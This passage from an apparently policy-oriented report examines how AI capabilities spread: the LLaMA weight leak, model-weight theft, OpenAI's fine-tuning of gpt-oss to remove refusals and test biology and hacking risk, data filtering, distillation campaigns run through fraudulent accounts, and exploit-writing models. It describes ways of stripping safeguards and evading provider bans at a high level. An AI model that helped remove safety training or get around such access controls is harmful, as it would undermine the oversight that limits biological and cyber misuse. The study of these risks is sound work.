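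The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. Lack of practical skill was evidently still a high barrier for complete novices in the summer of 2025, with or without AI.

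The trial is less reassuring about late 2026, because participants used models that are now more than a year old and newer ones are much more capable. It also doesn't show how much AI helps people with some training, such as biology graduates, who may be better able to act on good advice. A new trial with current models and participants of varying experience would be more informative than another written test, because the written tests failed to predict what novices could do in the lab.

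If AI advice does lower the skill barrier, getting the DNA will be the main obstacle for more people, and each provider that doesn't screen orders will pose a greater risk. Some people may also get around their lack of manual skill by paying others to do the work. Mehta and Hopkins expect automated laboratories to compound the risks from AI. However, a laboratory that runs experiments remotely could check its customers as a DNA provider does, and a government could require it to do so.

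## Leaked and openly released model weights

A language model's developer has to exercise control before the weights leave its machines, because most of what the model does requires no later purchase that a supplier could refuse. By contrast, a DNA provider can refuse an order decades after a virus's sequence became public. Meta's LLaMA leaked within about a week of its limited release to researchers in 2023. OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights in August 2025, after its researchers had tested how dangerous they could make the model by fine-tuning it. Nobody can recall either model, but OpenAI knew far more about its model before the weights became public than Meta did.

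### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. It published the code for running the models and a paper on how it had trained them, but shared the weights only with applicants it approved case by case. Academics, officials, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply. The licence allowed only noncommercial research.

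On March 3 someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Users download a torrent by passing pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone else then proposed adding the link to Meta's code page for the model. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak, and said it still thought its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness".

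On March 6, Meta asked the hosting site Hugging Face to remove copies, and it complied. On March 20, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, where programmers share code. The notice named a repository that held a script for downloading the weights, and alleged that most copies of that repository infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

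By then people were running LLaMA at home. Willison (2023) describes in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* how Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released a program called llama.cpp on March 10. It stored each parameter in 4 bits, which cut the smallest LLaMA to about 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter version to just under 8 GB. Willison ran both on a laptop. Meta had reported that the larger of the two beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and a model of GPT-3's size usually needed several data-centre chips costing more than $8,000 each. By March 13 hobbyists had the smallest version running on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, at 10 seconds per token, and on a phone at 26 seconds per token. Both were too slow to be practical, but the laptop version was usable.

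Developers soon built cheap derivatives of LLaMA. On March 13 a Stanford laboratory released Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and a programmer soon showed how to do similar training within hours on one gaming graphics card. The technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a small separate file, so people could share their changes without sharing anything that belonged to Meta. A Google employee's internal memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, gives the training cost of two further derivatives, Vicuna and Koala, as $300 and $100. In more than half of comparisons, users either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference. The memo was right that adapting a model costs little once somebody else has paid for the pre-training, but its prediction that open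 models would overtake those of Google and OpenAI had still not come true in late 2026.

### How long Meta had to recall it

Reversing the spread of a capability requires that its holders are known, that someone has power over them, that deletion is verified, and that nobody rebuilds the capability soon afterwards. Within days, Meta could no longer meet all four conditions for its model weights.

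| Date in 2023 | Event | What a recall would have required |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Meta invites applications | Writing to a list of approved recipients and trusting their replies |
| March 3 | The torrent appears | Finding every stranger who had downloaded it, in any country |
| March 6 | Hugging Face removes copies | The same, since private copies remained |
| March 10 | llama.cpp comes out | Searching home laptops as well as servers |
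| March 13 | Stanford releases Alpaca | Tracing altered versions too |
| March 21 | GitHub disables 403 repositories | All of the above |

Even in the first week, Meta could not have verified that anyone had deleted the weights, but it knew whom it had approved and could hold them to a licence. After the weights leaked by torrent on March 3, Meta lost track of who had them, probably within hours. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models total about 235 GB, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in a little over five hours. The smallest takes 18 minutes. Once one stranger had finished downloading and kept a private copy, closing the torrent would have achieved little. Meta sent its first removal requests three days after the leak and its notice to GitHub seventeen days after it.

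There was also little chance of stopping someone from rebuilding LLaMA. Meta had trained it only on public data and described the method, and in April the company Together began publishing a reproduction of the training data. On July 18 Meta itself released a better model, Llama 2, with public weights and a licence that allowed many commercial uses. If Meta would have released Llama 2 even without the leak, the leak brought public weights of LLaMA's quality forward by about four and a half months.

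In seven days, LLaMA went from being available only to vetted users to running on ordinary computers, skipping the stages in between. Its spread was irreversible from the start of that week and nearly complete by the end, at least for the smaller versions. Meta's licence still constrained companies to some extent, because they had assets and reputations to lose and could not safely build products on the leaked file. But prosecuting individuals was impractical, as the Google memo noted.

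In June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that the company seemed not to have meaningfully assessed the risk and should have known that the model would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and why it had not let them use the model through a service instead. The complaint about foresight is hard to answer, because if Meta had approved 200 people and each independently had a 99% chance of keeping the file private, the chance that nobody leaked it would have been about 13%.

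The senators had less evidence of harm. LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But three months after the leak, their examples of actual use were automated conversations on a dating app and a Stanford chatbot that its makers had withdrawn because it gave wrong answers. An irreversible leak of a weak model may do little damage. Meta could not have known this from its own tests, since its published documents covered little beyond measurements of bias.

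### Protecting weights from theft

Meta's weights left through the front door, but a developer that sends its weights to nobody still has to protect the file. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional criminals looking for easy targets;
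3. crime syndicates and the developer's own insiders;
4. routine operations by the most capable state hackers;
5. those same states' top-priority operations.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the full report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. The report estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. Its fifth security level, SL5, is so demanding that specialists were still writing requirements for it in 2026. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the attackers at this level as institutions with state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

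The know-how for training a model is harder to guard than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal it and points out that it cannot be isolated in one file, because it is spread across code, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. Some of it could leak in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Weights are easier to defend because they can be locked up as a single thing, but that also makes losing them worse.

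As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. A developer that discovered such a theft might have commercial or legal reasons to say little about it.

### Testing gpt-oss for the worst case

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, developers usually judged the risk of an open release by counting how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests the published version, whereas a determined attacker will alter the model first. The researchers, all at OpenAI, therefore altered the larger of the two gpt-oss models (roughly 120 billion parameters, against 20 billion for the smaller) themselves before its release.

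The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and several million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not train such a model from scratch but could further train an existing one. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

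For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions. They also had o3, OpenAI's closed model, plant errors in laboratory protocols for it to find. The published gpt-oss scores zero on a test about the stages of creating a biological threat, but this score is misleading because the model declines to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20% on the same test. It still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

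OpenAI used the "High" level in its policy on severe risks as its threshold. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

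Training the model for hacking had much less effect. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden string, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. Its scores on those puzzles rose only within the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up early, and training on more puzzles did not fix these problems. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off alarms.

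According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company published the gpt-oss weights after an internal safety panel concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

### Limits of the test

The comparison with other open models probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba appeared weaker than an attacker could have made them. Correcting for this would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little.

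The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High has no such margin for error. The training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the agent software was basic. The researchers also did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pre-training, which a patient attacker with access to the literature might do. Fixing any of these weaknesses could have raised the scores. Most of the biology tests were also written ones, and the 2025 laboratory trial with novices showed that such tests poorly predict what people can do in the lab.

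A test also covers only the methods available when it is run, and people can apply better methods to public weights later. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang wants developers to specify beforehand the assumed attacker's skill, money, organisation and time, which OpenAI did in part. A result for an attacker with a few million dollars is weak evidence of what a state with a hundred times as much could do.

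Even so, few developers have followed the study's example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. They count more than 3 million downloads of the larger gpt-oss model a month, so OpenAI could no longer recall the model if its assessment proved wrong.

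### Filtering the training data

If an attacker can remove safeguards added at the end of training, a developer can try leaving dangerous material out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some without texts on dangerous biology.

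Their filter first searched every document for blocklisted words such as "pathogen" and flagged those containing two or more. About 92% of documents fell below that threshold and passed. A small language model then checked the flagged documents and rejected those that seemed to contain dangerous knowledge. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training data, including much harmless biology. The researchers still found no loss of ability outside the filtered subject.

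They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology papers related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, far more than defences added after training had withstood. Benign fine-tuning on encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those post-training defences but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

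These results are impressive, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Resistance to a $100 attack will stop a casual user, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone spent $100,000. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, raise a similar doubt and add that nobody knows whether finding suitable training data would slow an attacker down.

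O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous text that someone gave them. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text. Such an attacker would still have to find the text, and could then read it without a model.

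The evidence comes from small models and multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons, not from anyone trying to make one. Such questions can be easy to answer without the relevant knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that a model could guess from the choices alone, which makes their result more trustworthy.

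OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the weight of several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The two findings may be compatible, because a model trained on half as much material about a subject can still learn it, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything they could find. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a habit such as rudeness. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because defending a program requires much of the same knowledge as attacking one.

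### Tamper-resistant training and staged release

Other researchers try to make finished models resist fine-tuning. Some simulate the attack during training and adjust the weights so that it fails, while others try to erase particular knowledge (unlearning). Developers of these methods often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other teams attack the same models, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason is that late training mostly suppresses a capability without removing it, and fine-tuning undoes the suppression. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training a model on false biology. This did not reliably suppress the dangerous knowledge and sometimes raised test scores, perhaps because the model became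 better at recognising biological language.

In a staged release, such as that of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the developer watches what early users do before publishing the weights, which can't be undone. The stages are valuable only if the developer is willing to stop. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made its closed GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and returned users to the previous version. It could not do that with gpt-oss, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them.

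Casper and colleagues also examine forms of release between fully open and fully closed. A developer might publish most of a model's layers and run the rest on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and nobody knows how much the developer would have to hold back to prevent this. Constant traffic between the user's machine and the server also slows the model down. An encrypted model that only its developer can unlock for each query is possible in principle, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 are tens of thousands of times bigger. Tying a model to approved hardware would require secure chips that few users have.

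Casper and colleagues list 16 problems, several of which concern what happens after publication. Thousands of modified models circulate with their safeguards removed, and nobody has an affordable way to test them all. Researchers can embed a watermark in the weights or compare two models statistically to see whether one was derived from the other. These methods could help a hosting site recognise a forbidden model under a new name, or help investigators trace its origin, though attackers may be able to damage the watermarks. The methods work only on copies that someone can inspect, so they can't identify a copy kept privately on a disk.

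### Marginal risk and many small steps

OpenAI argued for releasing gpt-oss based on its marginal risk, a standard that Kapoor and colleagues set out in 2024. Zhang defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do. Under this standard, critics can't blame a model for providing information that people could find in a library. The standard also fits the rule that the least controlled copy determines a capability's stage.

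How much an open release changes depends on what it is compared with. LLaMA gave people few new abilities compared with GPT-3, but OpenAI could refuse GPT-3's customers or cut them off, and nobody could do that to LLaMA's users. A developer that compares its open model only with closed ones leaves out this loss of control. Wallace and colleagues gave particular weight to comparisons with other open-weight models because OpenAI could not intervene after release.

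Small gains can also add up, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test marks a dangerous level, that the best open-weight model scores 40, and that developers consider a gain of 3 points marginal. If each new release scored 3 points higher than the last, the seventh would reach 61. Every developer could truthfully say that its model added little to what was already available, because each release raises the baseline for the next.

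Developers could measure marginal risk against the models available on a fixed date instead of the latest model, or add an absolute limit that no open release may cross. Wallace and colleagues favour considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk. A limit works only if every capable developer observes it. But if developers consider only marginal risk, none of them has a reason to stop, and each can treat the previous release as someone else's responsibility. Bodies in the British and American governments have listed restrictions on publishing weights among the strongest safeguards available. According to Zhang, neither country has a clear procedure for deciding when to use them.

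## Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer part of a closed model's capability into public weights without any leak or theft. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But a distiller needs a steady supply of answers, which the developer can restrict.

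### Learning from probabilities or from text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) set out the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A large model, the teacher, gives each possible answer i a raw score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it evens out the probabilities, which makes the differences between unlikely answers easier to learn from. A second and usually smaller model, the student, computes its own probabilities qᵢ in the same way. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

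L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

The small probabilities are useful because they record which things the teacher treats as similar. An image model shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times higher than "carrot". On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a small network built by Hinton and colleagues made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after distillation from a large network, which itself made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, although it had learned about them only from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

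A language model produces a set of probabilities like this for every token it writes. Someone with the weights can read all of them, but a paying customer usually sees only the token that the model picked. The customer therefore has to train the student on the text alone, with the loss

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning on text that another model wrote. Over enough answers it pushes the student towards the same probabilities as the first loss does at T = 1, but it needs far more data. To estimate the probability of a token that the teacher picks once in 1,000 times, with an error of about 10%, a customer would have to send the same prompt roughly 100,000 times.

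The teacher's written reasoning makes up for some of this, because it shows the student how to reach an answer. A distiller can also ask the teacher to grade the student's attempts or write practice problems for reinforcement learning.

Early results were modest. In 2023, the Stanford team spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, which it used to turn LLaMA into Alpaca. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested similar imitations of ChatGPT in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the imitations had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style, and on tests of knowledge and problem-solving they closed little of the gap except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

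Those students were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and they learned from chat answers instead of long reasoning. In its January 2025 technical report on R1, DeepSeek described fine-tuning an open model of 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while the same starting model scored 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning instead. At least in mathematics, a student can learn much more than style from a strong teacher's reasoning.

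### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had got around this restriction with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later made two accusations against Alibaba, the first in a June letter to US lawmakers, which Kanchwala describes in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, and the second in September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

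| Company accused | Disclosed in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | over 150,000 | among the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | over 3.4 million | hundreds of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February | over 13 million | among the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June | over 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 |
| Alibaba (May to July) | September | over 151 million | over 3,500 |

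The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so they should not be added together.

Many of the accounts belonged to resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request often looked harmless, but Anthropic noticed the campaigns because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, such as coding or using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against a marking scheme. It also asked for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

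These quantities are large for fine-tuning but small compared with pre-training data. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges total about 150 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of the 28.5 trillion that Z.ai's team used to train GLM-5. A distiller still has to build a capable base model before the copied answers can improve it.

On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) about Chinese developers' distillation of American models. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training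 cost figure misleading because it leaves out what the company spent on collecting answers. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), the agencies accuse Z.ai of having extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was released until August 2025 or later. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, though not in the period given. The list for Moonshot AI includes the smaller gpt-oss model, which anyone may download and query as often as they like.

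The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry had said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and it now threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies published no evidence.

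The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and says leading developers routinely use it on their own models. The dispute is about permission and false identities, which the ministry did not address in its reply. Anthropic gives the more detailed account of whether the campaigns happened. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and that MiniMax's activity matched the company's published release plans. But outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls against them. The claim that large-scale copying took place is still fairly well supported, but there is much less support for the claim that these companies' progress depends on it.

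### Did Kimi K3 come from Claude?

On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of building Kimi K3 by covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 had come out on July 15, and joked that the company had trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts also dismissed the charge for lack of evidence.

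Xian's dates rule out Moonshot having built the whole model from Fable's answers, but not a late round of fine-tuning on them. At the peak rate Anthropic reported for Alibaba, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, 15 days would yield over 40 million. The window may have been longer, because Willison (2026) was already quoting Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards on June 10. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentioned one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Still, Moonshot did a great deal that it could not have copied from answers. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a model of 2.8 trillion parameters with the company's own designs for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one token to others.

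Before Moonshot published the weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and records how far it gets towards a working exploit. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, which is about 20 hours' work for a human expert.

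| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The evaluators note that the network had no active defenders and that K3's overall hacking score was based on only one benchmark, ExploitBench.

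The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains why K3 did so much worse at exploits than on general tests. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so answers collected from Claude would contain a lot of coding and very little exploit-writing. A model trained on them would learn much more about the first than the second. The evaluators had switched off the filters on the closed models, so they measured skills that a distiller could hardly have copied.

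The mechanism is plausible, and it agrees with the finding of Gudibande and colleagues that imitation helps mainly where the copied answers cover the task. But the results can be explained without it. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had already estimated that open models lag by four to seven months at hacking, and K3 fits that range. Doubleword found an average lag of just under five months across 18 varied benchmarks, so K3's weakness at hacking looks close to normal for an open model. Switching off the filters shows that the American models have the skill, but it doesn't explain why K3 lacks it.

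Moonshot's next release also counts somewhat against the suggestion. When the company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before publishing the weights. If filtered answers had been the main thing holding Moonshot back, there would have been less to reduce.

A better test would compare K3 with the American models on problems as hard as exploit-writing that no filter blocks, such as finding obscure faults in the same browser code. If K3 trailed just as far on those, the filters could not be the reason. No such comparison appears to exist. Distillation may contribute to the gap, but a shortage of computing power or of the company's own training on exploits would explain it equally well.

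### Cutting off the supply

A thief who copies a model's weights has everything the model can do and never needs to return, while a distiller has only a collection of the model's answers, which loses value as better models come out. To keep up, the distiller must query each new generation, which gives the developer another chance to refuse. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

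The developer can't take back answers it has already sent. They are ordinary text, which the distiller can copy, share and use to train later models, and the student models may have public weights. Any capability that has already been copied has therefore spread as irreversibly as it would through a leak, but further copying remains under some control.

Developers look for coordinated groups of accounts, verify customers more strictly and exchange warnings with cloud companies and one another. They also restrict access to reasoning, the most valuable material. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning to business customers only in encrypted form. According to its notice *Preserved thinking*, distillers found a way to extract the contents, so Anthropic limited how customers can reuse these records. On several models, only the account that created a record, or a linked account, can now use it. Anthropic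 can therefore reduce the value of some material that a distiller already holds, because banning the distiller's account makes any stored reasoning that has not yet been extracted much harder to use.

Bans mostly raise the distiller's costs. Distillers in the February cases averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so they would have needed about twice as many accounts if Anthropic had found each one twice as quickly. Determined customers also come back after a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned an unrelated group that was reselling Claude to virologists in countries Anthropic does not serve, and the group was using Claude again within days.

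The joint advisory also recommends subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the distillers learn less from them. Honest customers would sometimes get the worse answers too. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. Among a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so more than 90% of those receiving worse answers would be honest. Checking groups of accounts instead of individual accounts would reduce the errors.

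Hidden changes can also damage customers' trust in a developer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly made the model less effective for people developing competing AI models, although its measures against distillation were visible to users. After complaints, it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune.

### The delay to GLM-5.5

Evidence that these defences work comes mainly from one news report. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by November 26, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said new US limits on computing power could push the release into the first quarter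 of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not comment.

A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and developers often miss release dates for ordinary reasons. A model of about 3 trillion parameters, four times the size of GLM-5.2, would be hard to train on schedule anyway. But the account fits the timing of Anthropic's limits on reusing reasoning, which first applied to accounts opened on or after August 31 and covered every business account on its newest models by the time those models came out in November.

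Even if the source is right, the defences slowed one model but did not stop the company. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a redesigned version of its existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said it matched models three or four times as large. Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro earlier that month, though it may have gathered any copied answers before the new limits applied. A delay of a few months would still be worth having, because closed models led open ones by only about that long in 2026.

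### American law and sanctions

Existing law gives developers little help. Shen's experts point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's answers. A distiller breaks the developer's terms of use, but an American company would struggle to enforce them against a firm in China. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that US laws on computer fraud and trade secrets could counter large state-backed campaigns.

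Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in April. It would have the government assess foreign campaigns against closed American models and publish a list of the companies responsible. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, says the bill would also authorise sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's page on it. The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill's aim but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

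The bill appears to have gone no further. On November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, but Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them as measures on chips. If Congress does not pass the distillation bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

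The US government could put companies on the Entity List without a new law. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, it had not listed any company over distillation. A listing might deter future campaigns by making them more expensive, particularly for companies that want American chips or customers. It would not affect answers those companies have already collected or models they have already published.

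## AI that writes software exploits: from restricted access to public weights in 2026

In early April 2026, only Anthropic appears to have had a model that could build complete software exploits without human help. By the end of August, anyone with a large enough server could download and run a Chinese model that did this almost as well. Anthropic had meanwhile given selected defenders a head start, so the case tests Toner's adaptation buffer.

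### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Turning a flaw into a working exploit can be most of an attacker's work, because modern software has several layers of defence. Browsers such as Firefox handle web pages in a sandbox, a sealed-off process that limits what a malicious page can do. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a number of the flaws AI found in Firefox were ways out of the sandbox. An attacker can use these only after taking over the sealed-off process through another flaw.

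Models became good at finding software flaws before they became good at exploiting them. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, which Anthropic says is equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025. Opus 4.6 also wrote some exploits, but the browser's sandbox would have contained them, and Anthropic described the model's attack as one component of a complete exploit.

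CyberGym tests how well a model can find known flaws in real software, while ExploitBench tests how well it can write exploits. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A government that looked only at CyberGym would have thought the Chinese model was ahead.

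Counts of flaws also need care, because many apparent discoveries turn out not to be new flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that CyberGym's creators recorded 759 crashes, which manual checking reduced to 9 confirmed new flaws, about one in 84.

### From selected defenders to public weights

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | Selected defenders |
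| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows a similar jump in hacking skill | OpenAI's customers, behind filters |
| June 12 | The US government restricts foreign access to Anthropic's best models | Fewer of Anthropic's customers |
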